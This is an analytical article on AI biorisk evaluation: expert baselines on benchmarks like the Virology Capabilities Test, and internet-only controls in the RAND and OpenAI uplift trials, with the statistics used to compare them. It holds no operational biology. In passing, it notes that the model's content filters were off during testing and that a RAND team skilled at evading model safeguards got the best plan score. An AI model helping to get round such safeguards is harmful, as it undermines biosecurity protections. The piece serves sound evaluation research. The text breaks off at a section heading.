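# What AI biology benchmarks and uplift trials measure against: expert baselines and internet-only controls

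## What a biology benchmark and an uplift trial each compare

In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting, according to a post on AI safety testing by the evaluation group METR. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that summer in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, some with access to o3 and similar models and others with only the internet. The trial found no significant gain from access to the models, as 5.2% of the novices who had it finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

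Both results bear on whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could help someone with little training do dangerous biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the main methods evaluators use to find out: automated tests, red-teaming (in which specialists probe a model for dangerous answers) and human uplift trials.

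Most of the automated tests are benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of marking the answers. A program puts the questions to a model, marks the replies and reports a score. A score of 60% means little by itself, so many biology benchmarks also have an expert baseline, which is the score specialists get on the same questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting such tests, gives two reasons for choosing experts. Evaluators often treat expert-level performance as the mark of high competence, and human ability is a more stable comparison than the score of the latest rival model.

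An uplift trial tests similar people on the same task, letting some of them use AI models and withholding the models from the rest. The participants without models are the control group. In most of the biology trials, they are novices who may search the internet, which makes them an internet-only control. Hong and colleagues assigned participants to the two groups at random, so that differences between the people would be unlikely to explain a difference in results.

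The expert baseline and the control group are both counterfactual baselines, meaning they represent what would happen without the AI model. The expert baseline fits someone who would otherwise have asked a virologist, while the control group fits someone who would have used a search engine.

For trials, the relevant meaning of "uplift" is the change in human performance that access to a model causes, which can be negative. Organisations use the word more loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents its use for any gain in human performance from AI, for help with harmful tasks in particular, and, in OpenAI's case, for changes between one model version and the next.

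### Four scores and an identity

Suppose that four parties attempt the same set of tasks and that one marking scheme covers them all, with scores in per cent:

- M is the score of the model alone, with no human user.
- E is the expert baseline.
- A is the score of the assisted group, people with AI models as well as the internet.
- C is the score of the internet-only control.

A benchmark report usually gives M − E, the model's margin over experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the model scored 43.8% on the virology test and the virologists 22.1%, a margin of 21.7 points. A trial gives A − C, the uplift, which shares no term with M − E. In the laboratory, the uplift was −1.4 points.

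Some algebra connects them. Take M − E, add and subtract both A and C, and regroup:

$$M - E = (A - C) + (M - A) - (E - C)$$

A − C is uplift. M − A is how many more points the model scores alone than people score when working with it. METR's post describes trials as measuring a model's maximum capability combined with participants' ability to use it, and any weakness in that ability increases M − A. M − A can be negative if people contribute something the model lacks. E − C is the gap between experts and novices when neither has AI. It doesn't depend on any AI model, but it helps determine the margin in every report of a model beating experts.

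Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend that uplift studies measure three of these scores: people with ordinary tools (C), the model alone (M), and people with the model (A). They distinguish uplift, where A beats C, from synergy, where A beats both C and M. Novices who mostly pass on the model's answers but garble a few can show large uplift and no synergy. The design has no separate expert group because measuring uplift doesn't require one.

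### Why neither result implies the other

The numbers in this table are invented, to show what the identity permits.

| Invented case | E | M | C | A | M − E | A − C | M − A | E − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused model | 40 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Modest model | 40 | 30 | 5 | 25 | −10 | 20 | 5 | 35 |

In the unused-model case, the model scores 20 points above the experts, but novices who have it gain nothing, perhaps because they ask it vague questions or distrust it when it is right. In the modest-model case, the model scores 10 points below the experts, but novices who have it still gain 20 points, because they knew so little to begin with that even a mediocre model helps them a lot.

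*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon study by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), reports something close to the unused-model case. Non-experts drafted attack plans across the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains, some with a model and some with only a search engine. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The team assessed separately whether the instructions matched those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate and whether people did materially better with the model than with public tools alone. Plans written with the model sometimes earned the expert-equivalent rating, but the team confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. The expert rating applies to plans that people wrote with a model's help, so it is not strictly M − E. Still, the study found expert-grade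 output without confirmed uplift, including in biology.

METR's post notes that, until recently, companies could point to benchmarks on which models did worse than experts to help rule out risk. But a model that does worse than experts can still help novices a lot, so these results are weak evidence that uplift is low. If users never do better than the model would alone, then A is at most M, and uplift is at most M − C. The comparison that could rule out uplift is therefore between the model and internet-only novices, who usually score much lower than experts. However, users sometimes do better than the model alone, and then this bound doesn't hold. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found one test, a set of very hard short-answer questions, on which novices with models clearly outscored the best model working alone.

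McCaslin and colleagues make a more careful claim for expert baselines, that they can indicate whether a given model could raise a novice to expert level. That seems right, since a high M means there is something for users to extract. But M − A reflects how much they actually extract, and a benchmark without users can't measure that.

### Which way the baseline pushes

One tempting explanation of the puzzle is that the benchmark pits the model against people working without help, the trial pits it against people with the whole internet, and the tougher comparison shrinks the effect. The identity points the other way. Rearranged for uplift, it becomes:

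$$A - C = (M - E) + (E - C) - (M - A)$$

Going from a benchmark margin to an uplift figure takes two steps. The first replaces the experts with internet-only novices, who score lower, so the model's lead grows by E − C. The second replaces the model working alone with novices using the model, which shrinks the lead by M − A. In the modest-model case, the lead rises from −10 to 25, then falls to 20. In the unused-model case, it rises from 20 to 30, then falls to 0.

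So uplift exceeds the margin over experts whenever E − C is larger than M − A, and changing the comparison group from experts to novices tends to make the AI effect look larger. This tendency depends on experts outscoring novices. That is a safe assumption for virology questions, since Zhang and colleagues report about 22% for experts and 5% for internet-only novices on the virology test. It is less safe for facts that anyone can look up, or for tasks so hard that everybody scores near zero.

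Suppose, in the opening puzzle, that the written test and the laboratory work were a single task, with one model ahead of the experts and an uplift of zero. Then A − C would be zero, and M − A would equal M − C. The novices would have got nothing from the model beyond what they could already find on the web, so its whole advantage over them would have been wasted. Either users really do waste that much, or the two tasks differ so much that a score on one is a poor guide to the other. Hong and colleagues likewise hypothesize that benchmarks may miss some of the difficulty of laboratory work and that participants may have struggled to draw out what the models could do. Comparing against novices instead of experts cannot explain the smaller effect, because that change alone would have made the effect larger.

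### What the experts could use

The benchmark experts and the trial's control group could both use the internet but could not ask other people for help. On the multiple-response benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used, including the virology test, experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything they found helpful except language models and colleagues. Hong and colleagues set nearly the same rule for the novices in their control group, who could use search engines, public databases, online textbooks and YouTube, and could read forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked AI tools and messaging apps.

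How far E can be relied on still depends on the conditions under which the experts were tested. McCaslin and colleagues want every report to state how long the experts had, what tools they could use and how the evaluators motivated them, because hurried or bored experts produce an artificially low baseline, which can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Zhang and colleagues allowed their novices up to an hour and a half per question on tests where the experts had at most half an hour. With equal time, the gap between experts and novices might well be wider than the published scores suggest.

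Benchmarks and uplift trials may allow roughly the same internet access, but they use different people. A benchmark's baseline comes from specialists, while an uplift trial usually recruits novices. Novices also vary in background, and Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than a complete beginner, because they can ask sharper questions and judge the replies. An uplift figure is therefore specific to the population tested. Neither M − E nor a novice trial measures how much experts would gain from a model. Measuring that would require comparing one group of experts with AI to another without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* finds that many of the capability thresholds meant to guide decisions about AI refer to expert-level work or increased human capability without specifying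 whether the humans in the comparison have AI.

The methods also differ in whether a person uses the model. In a benchmark run, a program gives the model a well-formed question written by a specialist, and the reply goes straight to the grader. In a trial, a participant has to work out what to ask, decide whether to believe the answer, and act on it.

The tasks also often differ in kind. The virology test consists of written questions, while Hong and colleagues' participants had to pipette accurately, keep cells alive and assemble DNA. M has no value for that work because a chatbot cannot do physical tasks, and the two-arm trial has A and C but no E. The identity needs all four scores on one task, so nobody can put the virology margin and the laboratory uplift into it and solve for the rest. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from studies that range from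 written questions to physical laboratory work. But a trial can use written questions, as Zhang and colleagues' did, which is why all four scores exist for some of their tests.

### Differences, risk ratios and odds ratios

The size of an effect depends on how it is calculated, even when the same two groups do the same task. If the scores in the earlier modest-model case are read as success rates, the control group succeeds 5% of the time and the assisted group 25%.

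The difference is 25 minus 5, or 20 percentage points. Out of every hundred novices, twenty more succeed.

The risk ratio is one rate divided by the other, 25/5 = 5. The name comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually bad. Here, the "risk" is the chance of success. Vaccaro and colleagues propose the same ratio, A/C, as the main measure of uplift for any kind of score.

The odds ratio divides one group's odds of success by the other's, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 25% success rate gives odds of 25 to 75, or 0.333, and a 5% rate gives odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053, so the odds ratio is about 6.3. When AI helps, the odds ratio is always larger than the risk ratio, and the two are close only if success is rare in both groups. Success was rare in both groups of the laboratory trial, where the risk ratio was 0.79 and the odds ratio, calculated from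 the same counts, was 0.78.

The same 20-point gain also produces larger ratios when the control group does badly. A rise from 50% to 70% has a risk ratio of only 1.4 and an odds ratio of 2.3. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the risk ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning sign of a novel capability and say it deserves the closest scrutiny. That makes sense if people truly couldn't do the task without assistance, but one lucky success in an assisted group of fifty, against none in the control group, would trigger the same warning.

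The argument about direction survives the change of scale. Dividing where the earlier identity subtracted gives

$$\frac{M}{E} = \frac{A}{C} \times \frac{M}{A} \div \frac{E}{C}$$

and the uplift ratio exceeds the model-to-expert ratio whenever E/C is larger than M/A. For the modest model, M/E is 0.75 and A/C is 5.

Published work has already confused odds ratios with risk ratios. Zhang and colleagues state that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than controls, but the interval they give for that figure is for an odds ratio. They report accuracies of roughly 5% for controls and just over 17% for novices with models, so the risk ratio is about 3.5 and the difference is about 12 percentage points. Chan and colleagues repeat the 4.16 as a multiple of accuracy, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* rounds it to four times.

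## The Virology Capabilities Test and other benchmarks scored against experts

o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organisation, and the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published in April 2025. Each of its 322 questions describes a virology experiment, usually with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that the test focuses on troubleshooting because ordinary exam questions cover published facts, while much of what makes laboratory work succeed is knowledge that people learn from colleagues rather than from textbooks. The VCT covers methods that could be used for either medicine or misuse, along with closely related ones, and leaves out a small amount of material that its makers judged too hazardous.

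### How SecureBio chose the questions

SecureBio recruited virologists by email and at the annual meeting of the American Society of Virology. It asked for at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and the virologists averaged almost six. Sixty-eight of them wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process. SecureBio then dropped any question that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 221 questions with an image and 101 with text only.

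The web-search filter makes sense for a test of scarce knowledge, since a question that anybody can look up shows little about what a model adds. But it also removes the questions that novices with only the internet would answer well, so their scores are low by design. Part of the gap between experts and novices on the VCT therefore comes from question selection, and the gap on virology work in general may well be smaller.

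### The virologists' 22.1%

SecureBio measured the expert baseline by giving virologists subsets of the questions in their self-reported areas of expertise. They worked under the time limit and rules already described, and averaged 22.1%. SecureBio does not state in its post how many virologists took part or what it paid them, so it is hard to judge how much effort the figure reflects.

o3 scored 43.8%, but on the whole test. The 21.7-point margin therefore compares averages over different sets of questions. The 94% figure is cleaner, because it compares o3 with each virologist on the questions that the virologist had answered. The matching also favours the humans, who would presumably do worse on virology methods picked at random. So the model's greater breadth can't be the whole explanation for its lead. It beat most specialists within their own specialties.

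Small subsets make individual scores noisy. A virologist who gets 22% of such questions right in the long run has about a 1 in 12 chance of scoring zero on a set of ten, and about a 1 in 20 chance of getting at least half right. In SecureBio's April 2026 tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the only specialist who outscored the model on a related benchmark had answered just two questions.

Each answer in the key records the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than it expected at identifying that consensus, while models are surprisingly good at it. Experts could therefore have lost some marks because they reasonably disagreed with the key. SecureBio also noticed a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the key.

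The ban on consulting colleagues probably lowers the experts' score too. The virologist who wrote the post recalls that he and his fellow researchers often discussed a failed experiment with several colleagues. Doing that during the test would presumably bring a virologist's answers closer to the consensus, and so to the answer key. The 22.1% measures specialists working alone, which is a weaker counterfactual than a functioning laboratory.

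### Why low scores are normal

The marking is strict, so a score of 22% for people answering questions in their own field is less poor than it sounds. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the person or model has to pick out the correct ones. An answer earns credit only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect one, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers an open model from the company Reflection.

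Suppose that someone judges each statement correctly with probability p, and that the judgements are independent. On a question with n statements, the chance of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = p^n$$

When p is 0.8, the chance of getting the whole question right is 41% with four statements, 21% with seven and 11% with ten. Random guessing on seven true-or-false statements gives a chance of less than 1%.

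All-or-nothing marking also widens the gap between experts and models. If every question had seven statements, the experts' score of 22.1% would correspond to judging about 81% of statements correctly, and the model's 43.8% to about 89%, so a lead of roughly eight points per statement would become nearly 22 points on the test. These figures are only illustrative, since the questions vary in length and a person who misunderstands the experiment will tend to get several statements wrong together. Still, the model's score is twice the experts' only under all-or-nothing marking, and the two would be much closer if each statement earned credit.

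### Scores since April 2025

When the VCT came out, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, second to o3 and ahead of 81% of the virologists. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, before its release, and it scored 52.0%, higher than any virologist who had taken the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to outscore all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group on June 26, 2026, scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

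OpenAI's biological content filters were off during both tests, so M in these reports measures how well the model answers without them. An ordinary user might not be able to get all of those answers.

Models that anyone can download have reached similar levels. A revised VCT, released in July 2026, has 279 questions, 107 of which are text-only. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports that on those 107, experts scored 21.1% and GLM-5.2, the best of 13 open models, scored 56.4%. GLM-5.2's score can't be compared directly with GPT-5.6 Sol's, which comes from a different set of questions.

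The percentile can't distinguish between models that outscore every expert. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both do, and so would a model that scored 90%.

### How expert baselines differ

SecureBio has since built other knowledge tests. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test use the VCT's format, while World-Class Biology requires free-text answers about very specialised research problems. The table also includes GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that Rein and colleagues published in 2024, and ABC-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can carry out computer-based biology tasks.

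| Benchmark | Answer format | Experts and conditions | Expert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Select all correct statements | Virologists on matched subsets; 15–30 minutes a question; no AI or colleagues | 22.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Select all correct statements | Biologists on matched subsets; same conditions | about 33% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Select all correct statements | Biologists on matched subsets; same conditions | 31% |
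| World-Class Biology | Free text, marked against a rubric | PhD-level biologists | about 14% |
| GPQA, all sciences | Choose one of four | Two specialists a question, holding or pursuing PhDs | 65% |
| ABC-Bench, DNA fragment design | Computer task, partial credit | 12 biologists; up to five hours and $200 a task; internet but no AI | 33% |
| ABC-Bench, synthesis screening | Computer task, partial credit | 13 biologists; same conditions | 22% |
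| ABC-Bench, laboratory robot | Computer task, partial credit | 9 biologists; same conditions | 20% |

The expert scores range from 14% to 65%, probably more because the questions and marking differ than because the quality of the experts does. Guessing scores 25% on GPQA and close to zero on the VCT. World-Class Biology tests knowledge that only a handful of people in the world have, so a low average among biologists with doctorates is unsurprising.

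GPQA has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and the experts' 65% score covers all three. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the score rises to 74% without the questions that the experts later identified as flawed.

Unusually for a benchmark, GPQA also has something close to an internet-only control. Skilled people from outside the field averaged 34% after spending more than 30 minutes per question with unrestricted web access. E − C is therefore 31 points, and the non-experts scored only nine points above guessing. GPQA's questions, like the VCT's, were meant to be hard to solve with a web search, so the non-experts' low score partly reflects success in writing such questions.

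GPQA Diamond, the version that AI developers commonly report, can't be used in the same way. It keeps 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The gap between those people's scores on Diamond therefore results from the selection and provides no new information.

LAB-Bench, which the research organisation FutureHouse published in 2024, has multiple-choice questions on practical research tasks such as interpreting figures and planning the cloning of DNA. Its ProtocolQA section inserts errors into published laboratory protocols and asks how to fix them. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, doubt that these artificial errors resemble those people make in practice. OpenAI uses an open-ended ProtocolQA, in which the model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list, and xAI's model card for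 Grok 4.6 lists an open-ended version separately from LAB-Bench's multiple-choice questions. Removing the options makes the questions harder for people as well as models, so each version needs its own expert baseline.

### The experts who took ABC-Bench

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes its experts in unusual detail. The team recruited biologists with a relevant doctorate or equivalent industry experience, plus at least one year of molecular biology or cloning experience and two years of Python programming, and checked their CVs. To enforce the ban on AI, it reviewed screenshots taken while people worked and compared their submissions with answers from AI models. The $200 fee comes to $40 an hour for someone who used the full five hours.

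All eight models in the study beat the median expert on all three tasks. On the DNA fragment task, the published numbers imply that the experts' scores were very uneven. A model that scored 75% ranked above only seven of the twelve experts, while one that scored 76% ranked above eleven, so four experts must have scored about 75%. The top expert matched the best model's 100%. Those five scores account for the whole 33% expert average, so the other seven experts must have scored at or very near zero.

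So the median expert on that task scored about zero, and a model could beat the median by getting almost anything right. Liu and colleagues suggest that the experts scored poorly because the task required a Python script, whereas a biologist would normally use a dedicated design tool or work by hand. That seems more likely than seven qualified molecular biologists knowing nothing about a standard design problem. Several submissions contained programming errors, and although the team corrected simple syntax mistakes before marking, errors of logic still counted. The team recommends letting experts use their usual tools, and suspects that early feedback would have helped people divide their time better on later tasks.

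The instructions differed too. The human version contained more biological hints, because the team had collected the baseline with an earlier prompt and later found that newer models did better with less guidance. On the robot task, the models received a manual that the humans had to find online. These differences don't all favour one side, but they mean M and E come from slightly different tests. The models did succeed at the tasks, but it is much less certain how far they exceed what biologists could do on a normal working day.

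### Justen's comparison across eight benchmarks

In 2025, Lenni Justen, a co-author of the VCT, tested 27 models on eight biology benchmarks and compared their scores with existing expert baselines. According to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), the benchmarks included the VCT's text-only questions, the biology questions from GPQA, parts of LAB-Bench, and WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The best models beat the expert baselines on the VCT questions, GPQA's biology questions and LAB-Bench's cloning problems. They did so without tools, although the virologists who set the VCT baseline could search the web.

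Raw margins are hard to compare across tests, because a lead of 20 points means something different where experts score 22% than where they score 65%. Justen therefore normalised each result, with scores written as fractions:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{M - E}{1 - E}$$

A value of 0 means the model matches the experts, and 1 means it scores perfectly. Values in between give the fraction of the gap between the expert score and a perfect score that the model has closed. On the full VCT, o3's value is (0.438 − 0.221)/(1 − 0.221), or about 0.28. The same 21.7-point lead over experts who scored 65% would give 0.62.

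The measure let Justen show progress on very different tests in one chart, but it has drawbacks. Scores below the expert level depend heavily on the baseline. A model that gets everything wrong scores −0.28 if the experts managed 22.1% and −1.86 if they managed 65%. Errors in the answer key also keep a model from scoring 1. If a tenth of the keyed answers are wrong, a model that knows all the right ones scores about 90%, which gives a normalised score of 0.71 if the experts managed 65%.

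The main limitation of the normalisation is that it does not correct for problems in the baselines. The expert score, E, falls if experts are poorly motivated, use unfamiliar tools or cannot consult colleagues, and a lower E raises the result. Like the raw margin, the result does not measure uplift.

By then, Justen had found signs of saturation on three of the eight tests, including WMDP-Bio, meaning that the best models scored so high that the tests could hardly measure further improvement. In June 2025, Ho and Berg reached a similar conclusion about most public biorisk benchmarks, with the VCT as the main exception. They considered the VCT more informative than WMDP because it tests practical knowledge that is hard to find written down, while WMDP's questions often reminded them of a science quiz.

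### What a win over experts supports

If a model outscores specialists in their own specialties, on questions that a web search couldn't answer, it has knowledge that few people have. There is now strong evidence that models have such knowledge. On World-Class Biology, SecureBio measured 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while biologists with doctorates averaged about 14%. Differences in motivation or marking are unlikely to explain a gap that wide. SecureBio's explanation is that models have combined scattered information from papers, online forums and patents, so asking one resembles asking hundreds of specialists.

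The same comparison shows much less about what the model adds to a beginner's own research, since it has no internet-only score. ProtocolQA is an extreme case because, as Ho and Berg point out, someone planning harm could look up the correct public protocol and would then gain little from being able to spot an error inserted into it. The VCT's filter partly answers this objection. The non-experts who searched the web for answers were in effect a small internet-only control, though SecureBio used them to discard questions, not to measure uplift.

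It is also uncertain whether a beginner could use what the model knows. Hong and colleagues observe that questions in benchmarks like the VCT and LAB-Bench use an expert's technical language. The VCT also helps the model by listing the candidate statements, which nobody in a laboratory will have in advance.

SecureBio anticipated part of this objection. It concedes that asking such detailed questions takes some expertise, but argues that tutorials, manuals and AI models can bring a beginner to the point where expert help becomes necessary. The VCT covers the problems that virologists think people are most likely to fail at without that help. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that the beginner gets that far and can then describe the problem accurately, and the VCT tests neither. Even specialists don't automatically use a helpful model. When SecureBio asked some of its virologists whether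 a model that matched them on such problems would make them more productive, almost all expected large gains, yet none of them was using language models at work.

A written answer also can't show whether someone has the physical skill to carry it out. Ho and Berg suspect that sceptics somewhat overstate this obstacle, since virologists don't treat it as clearly more important than others, but Ho and Berg still think that physical trials are probably needed to settle the question. Robots may narrow the gap for some tasks. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write the control scripts for a laboratory robot, while a person supplied information and reported errors. All three runs assembled the intended DNA. The model's score can therefore be relevant to some physical work if the model has a suitable machine, though the experiment didn't test whether a novice could have arranged this.

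### Ruling out risk, while models scored below experts

Developers relied on expert baselines despite these gaps. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the company compares a model's knowledge with that of experts, and its usefulness with that of the internet. The knowledge test comes first because a developer can run it on every new model within hours and without participants. If the model scores far below specialists, the developer can argue that it has little scarce expertise to pass on, so a costly trial may not be needed.

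Ho and Berg regard poor benchmark results as a good sign that a model adds little risk, and good results as highly ambiguous. But even a poor result is only weak reassurance, as METR's argument implies. A model that scored 15% on the VCT would be clearly behind the virologists but still about ten percentage points ahead of internet-only novices.

The first model to beat the median virologist on the VCT was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, fourteen months before the test came out. Leading models therefore already outscored the median expert when the test was published. Anthropic reports that Claude went from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year. When the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with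 basic scientific training develop biological weapons.

No longer being able to rule out a risk is different from demonstrating it. Ho and Berg judged that the available evaluations did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, but still thought Anthropic's precaution was largely justified. That seems the right way to treat a high score, which removes one argument for safety but does not measure how much help a novice would get.

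In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones. Once models outscore every expert who takes a knowledge test, the test can do little to support the judgement that a model lacks the capabilities relevant to novel weapons. Similarly, Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, write that a central aim at SecureBio in 2025 was to move from testing a model's knowledge of biology to testing whether the model meaningfully expands harmful capabilities.

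## The OpenAI and RAND trials of 2024

Two trials published about a week apart in early 2024 had already tested how much a language model helps its users. The research organisation RAND had teams plan fictional biological attacks, and OpenAI had individuals answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Each trial compared participants who had a language model and the internet with participants who had only the internet. Neither organisation found a statistically significant difference between the groups.

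Newer models have long surpassed the ones in these trials. RAND used two unnamed models available in summer 2023, and OpenAI used a version of GPT-4 from the same year. All of these models predate the first one to beat the median virologist on the VCT, so the trials and the benchmark results appear to conflict partly because they come from different generations of models. The trials still matter because later studies adopted their comparison group.

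### Why the control group had the internet

By 2023, several teams had shown that chatbots could produce worrying biological information. Chan and colleagues trace this concern to a classroom exercise at MIT, in which chatbots identified candidate pandemic pathogens in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) cites similar demonstrations, including tests of GPT-4, but notes that they do not show whether a model makes such information easier to get than the internet does. OpenAI knew of only one earlier study that had made this comparison, by RAND.

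RAND reasoned in much the same way. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested whether a model gives an attacker meaningfully more useful information than the attacker could find online. If it doesn't, an alarming answer from a chatbot adds little to the risk.

This control can be hard to beat because, as OpenAI found, dangerous material is easier to locate online than it had expected. That raises C and leaves less room for uplift. The VCT's web-search filter removed questions that could be answered easily online. Because the tasks differ in this way, the results would disagree somewhat even if every participant used the model perfectly.

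### RAND's planning teams

In RAND's main comparison, twelve teams of three people played attackers. Mouton and colleagues wrote four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company, and randomly assigned three teams to each. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had a model labelled LLM A, and one also had LLM B. Each team had seven weeks to write an attack plan, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

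The suggested make-up of each team was a strategist, at least one person with relevant biology experience and one with experience of language models. The result therefore provides little evidence about people with no training.

Four specialists in biology and four in security judged the plans, each group scoring feasibility in its own field from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They gave initial scores, discussed their disagreements in person over two days, and then scored again. The final measure, viability, combines the biological score B and the operational score O:

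$$\text{viability} = \sqrt{B \times O}$$

This geometric mean gives a lower result when a plan's two scores are uneven. A plan that scores 3 on both counts has a viability of 3.0, while one that scores 5 and 1 has a viability of 2.2, although both have an ordinary average of 3.

| Scenario | Internet only | LLM A and internet | LLM B and internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
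| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, which is 0.22 points below the internet-only teams. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 64% of the time if access to a model made no difference. Teams with a model scored 0.75 points lower on biology and 0.31 points higher on operations, but neither difference was statistically significant.

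No plan, with or without a model, scored in the range the judges considered satisfactory. A and C were therefore both low, which is a separate finding from the difference between them.

RAND also ran three extra teams on the third scenario. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 with LLM A and 1.25 with LLM B. These two teams were the closest to novices in the trial, but RAND had no similar team working with only the internet, so it isn't possible to tell from their scores whether the models helped them.

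The other extra team, which was skilled at getting around models' safeguards, scored 5.24 with LLM B, the highest of all fifteen. Only four judges scored its plan, and the plan did not go through the formal discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues attribute the team's success mainly to careful reading of academic papers, not to the model.

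### OpenAI's four groups

OpenAI tested individuals on shorter, more tightly defined tasks. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university-level biology course. Within each cohort, it randomly assigned 25 people to use the internet alone and 25 to use the internet and GPT-4.

Everyone attempted five written tasks, one for each stage that OpenAI distinguishes: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks, and had also supplied many of RAND's participants and two of its judges. Each task concerned a different agent and process, so that no participant would learn how to complete a whole project. Sessions lasted up to five hours, and the median participant finished in about three.

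An expert from Gryphon marked each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, and a second expert confirmed the marks. Neither expert knew whether the participant had used GPT-4. Accuracy measured whether an answer included the key steps, and anyone who missed an early step got no credit for later steps that depended on it. OpenAI also recorded how long participants took and how difficult they found each task.

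| Measure | Experts' gain with GPT-4 | Students' gain with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (10-point scale) | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness (10-point scale) | 0.82 | 0.41 |

OpenAI found no clear effect on innovation, time or perceived difficulty. It also warned that the gains in completeness may partly reflect GPT-4's wordiness, since people using search engines don't always write down every relevant detail they find.

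Some participants with access to GPT-4 never used it. The gains therefore measure the effect of access, which is the right measure for deciding whether to release the model, but they may understate how much it helps people who use it.

OpenAI compared group means for each combination of measure, task and cohort, for a total of fifty tests. At the usual 5% significance level, fifty tests of a model with no effect would produce two or three false positives on average. OpenAI therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Correcting for all fifty tests lowers the threshold from 5% to 0.1%, while correcting for only the ten accuracy tests lowers it to 0.5%. None of the differences was significant after the correction.

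### What the crossed design adds

OpenAI's trial tested both experts and students, with and without access to GPT-4. Comparing the two groups of experts gives the uplift for specialists, as in later trials by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, and comparing the two groups of students gives the uplift for people with less training. The experts without GPT-4 also provide an expert baseline, since they did the same tasks as the students and were marked the same way. If the students stand in for novices, the trial measures A, C and E in the earlier notation.

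The OpenAI trial has no M, because OpenAI didn't score GPT-4 working alone. OpenAI included people because they can adjust their questions, correct the model's mistakes and follow up. It evidently expected them to get more out of a model than a fixed set of questions would, which would make M − A smaller or even negative.

The comparison between students with GPT-4 and experts without it most directly addresses the fear that a model could replace years of training. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 brought the student average up to the expert baseline on two of the five tasks, magnification and formulation.

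The uplift on those two tasks was probably small. An average gain of 0.25 points over five tasks adds up to only 1.25 points. Unless students with GPT-4 did much worse on the other three tasks, they can't have closed a gap of much more than 1.25 points on those two combined. Even without GPT-4, students must already have been close to the experts on those tasks. When E − C is small, very little uplift can be enough to reach an expert baseline.

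OpenAI advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the cohorts. The students were more educated and experienced than it had intended, with a median age of 25, so they do not represent typical undergraduates well, let alone complete beginners.

The two gains are also hard to compare because the experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version with its safeguards. The experts' accuracy rose by 0.63 points more than the students', but this could be because the experts knew what to ask, because their model refused fewer requests, or because of chance. Giving both groups the same model would have ruled out the second explanation.

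### How much refusals explain

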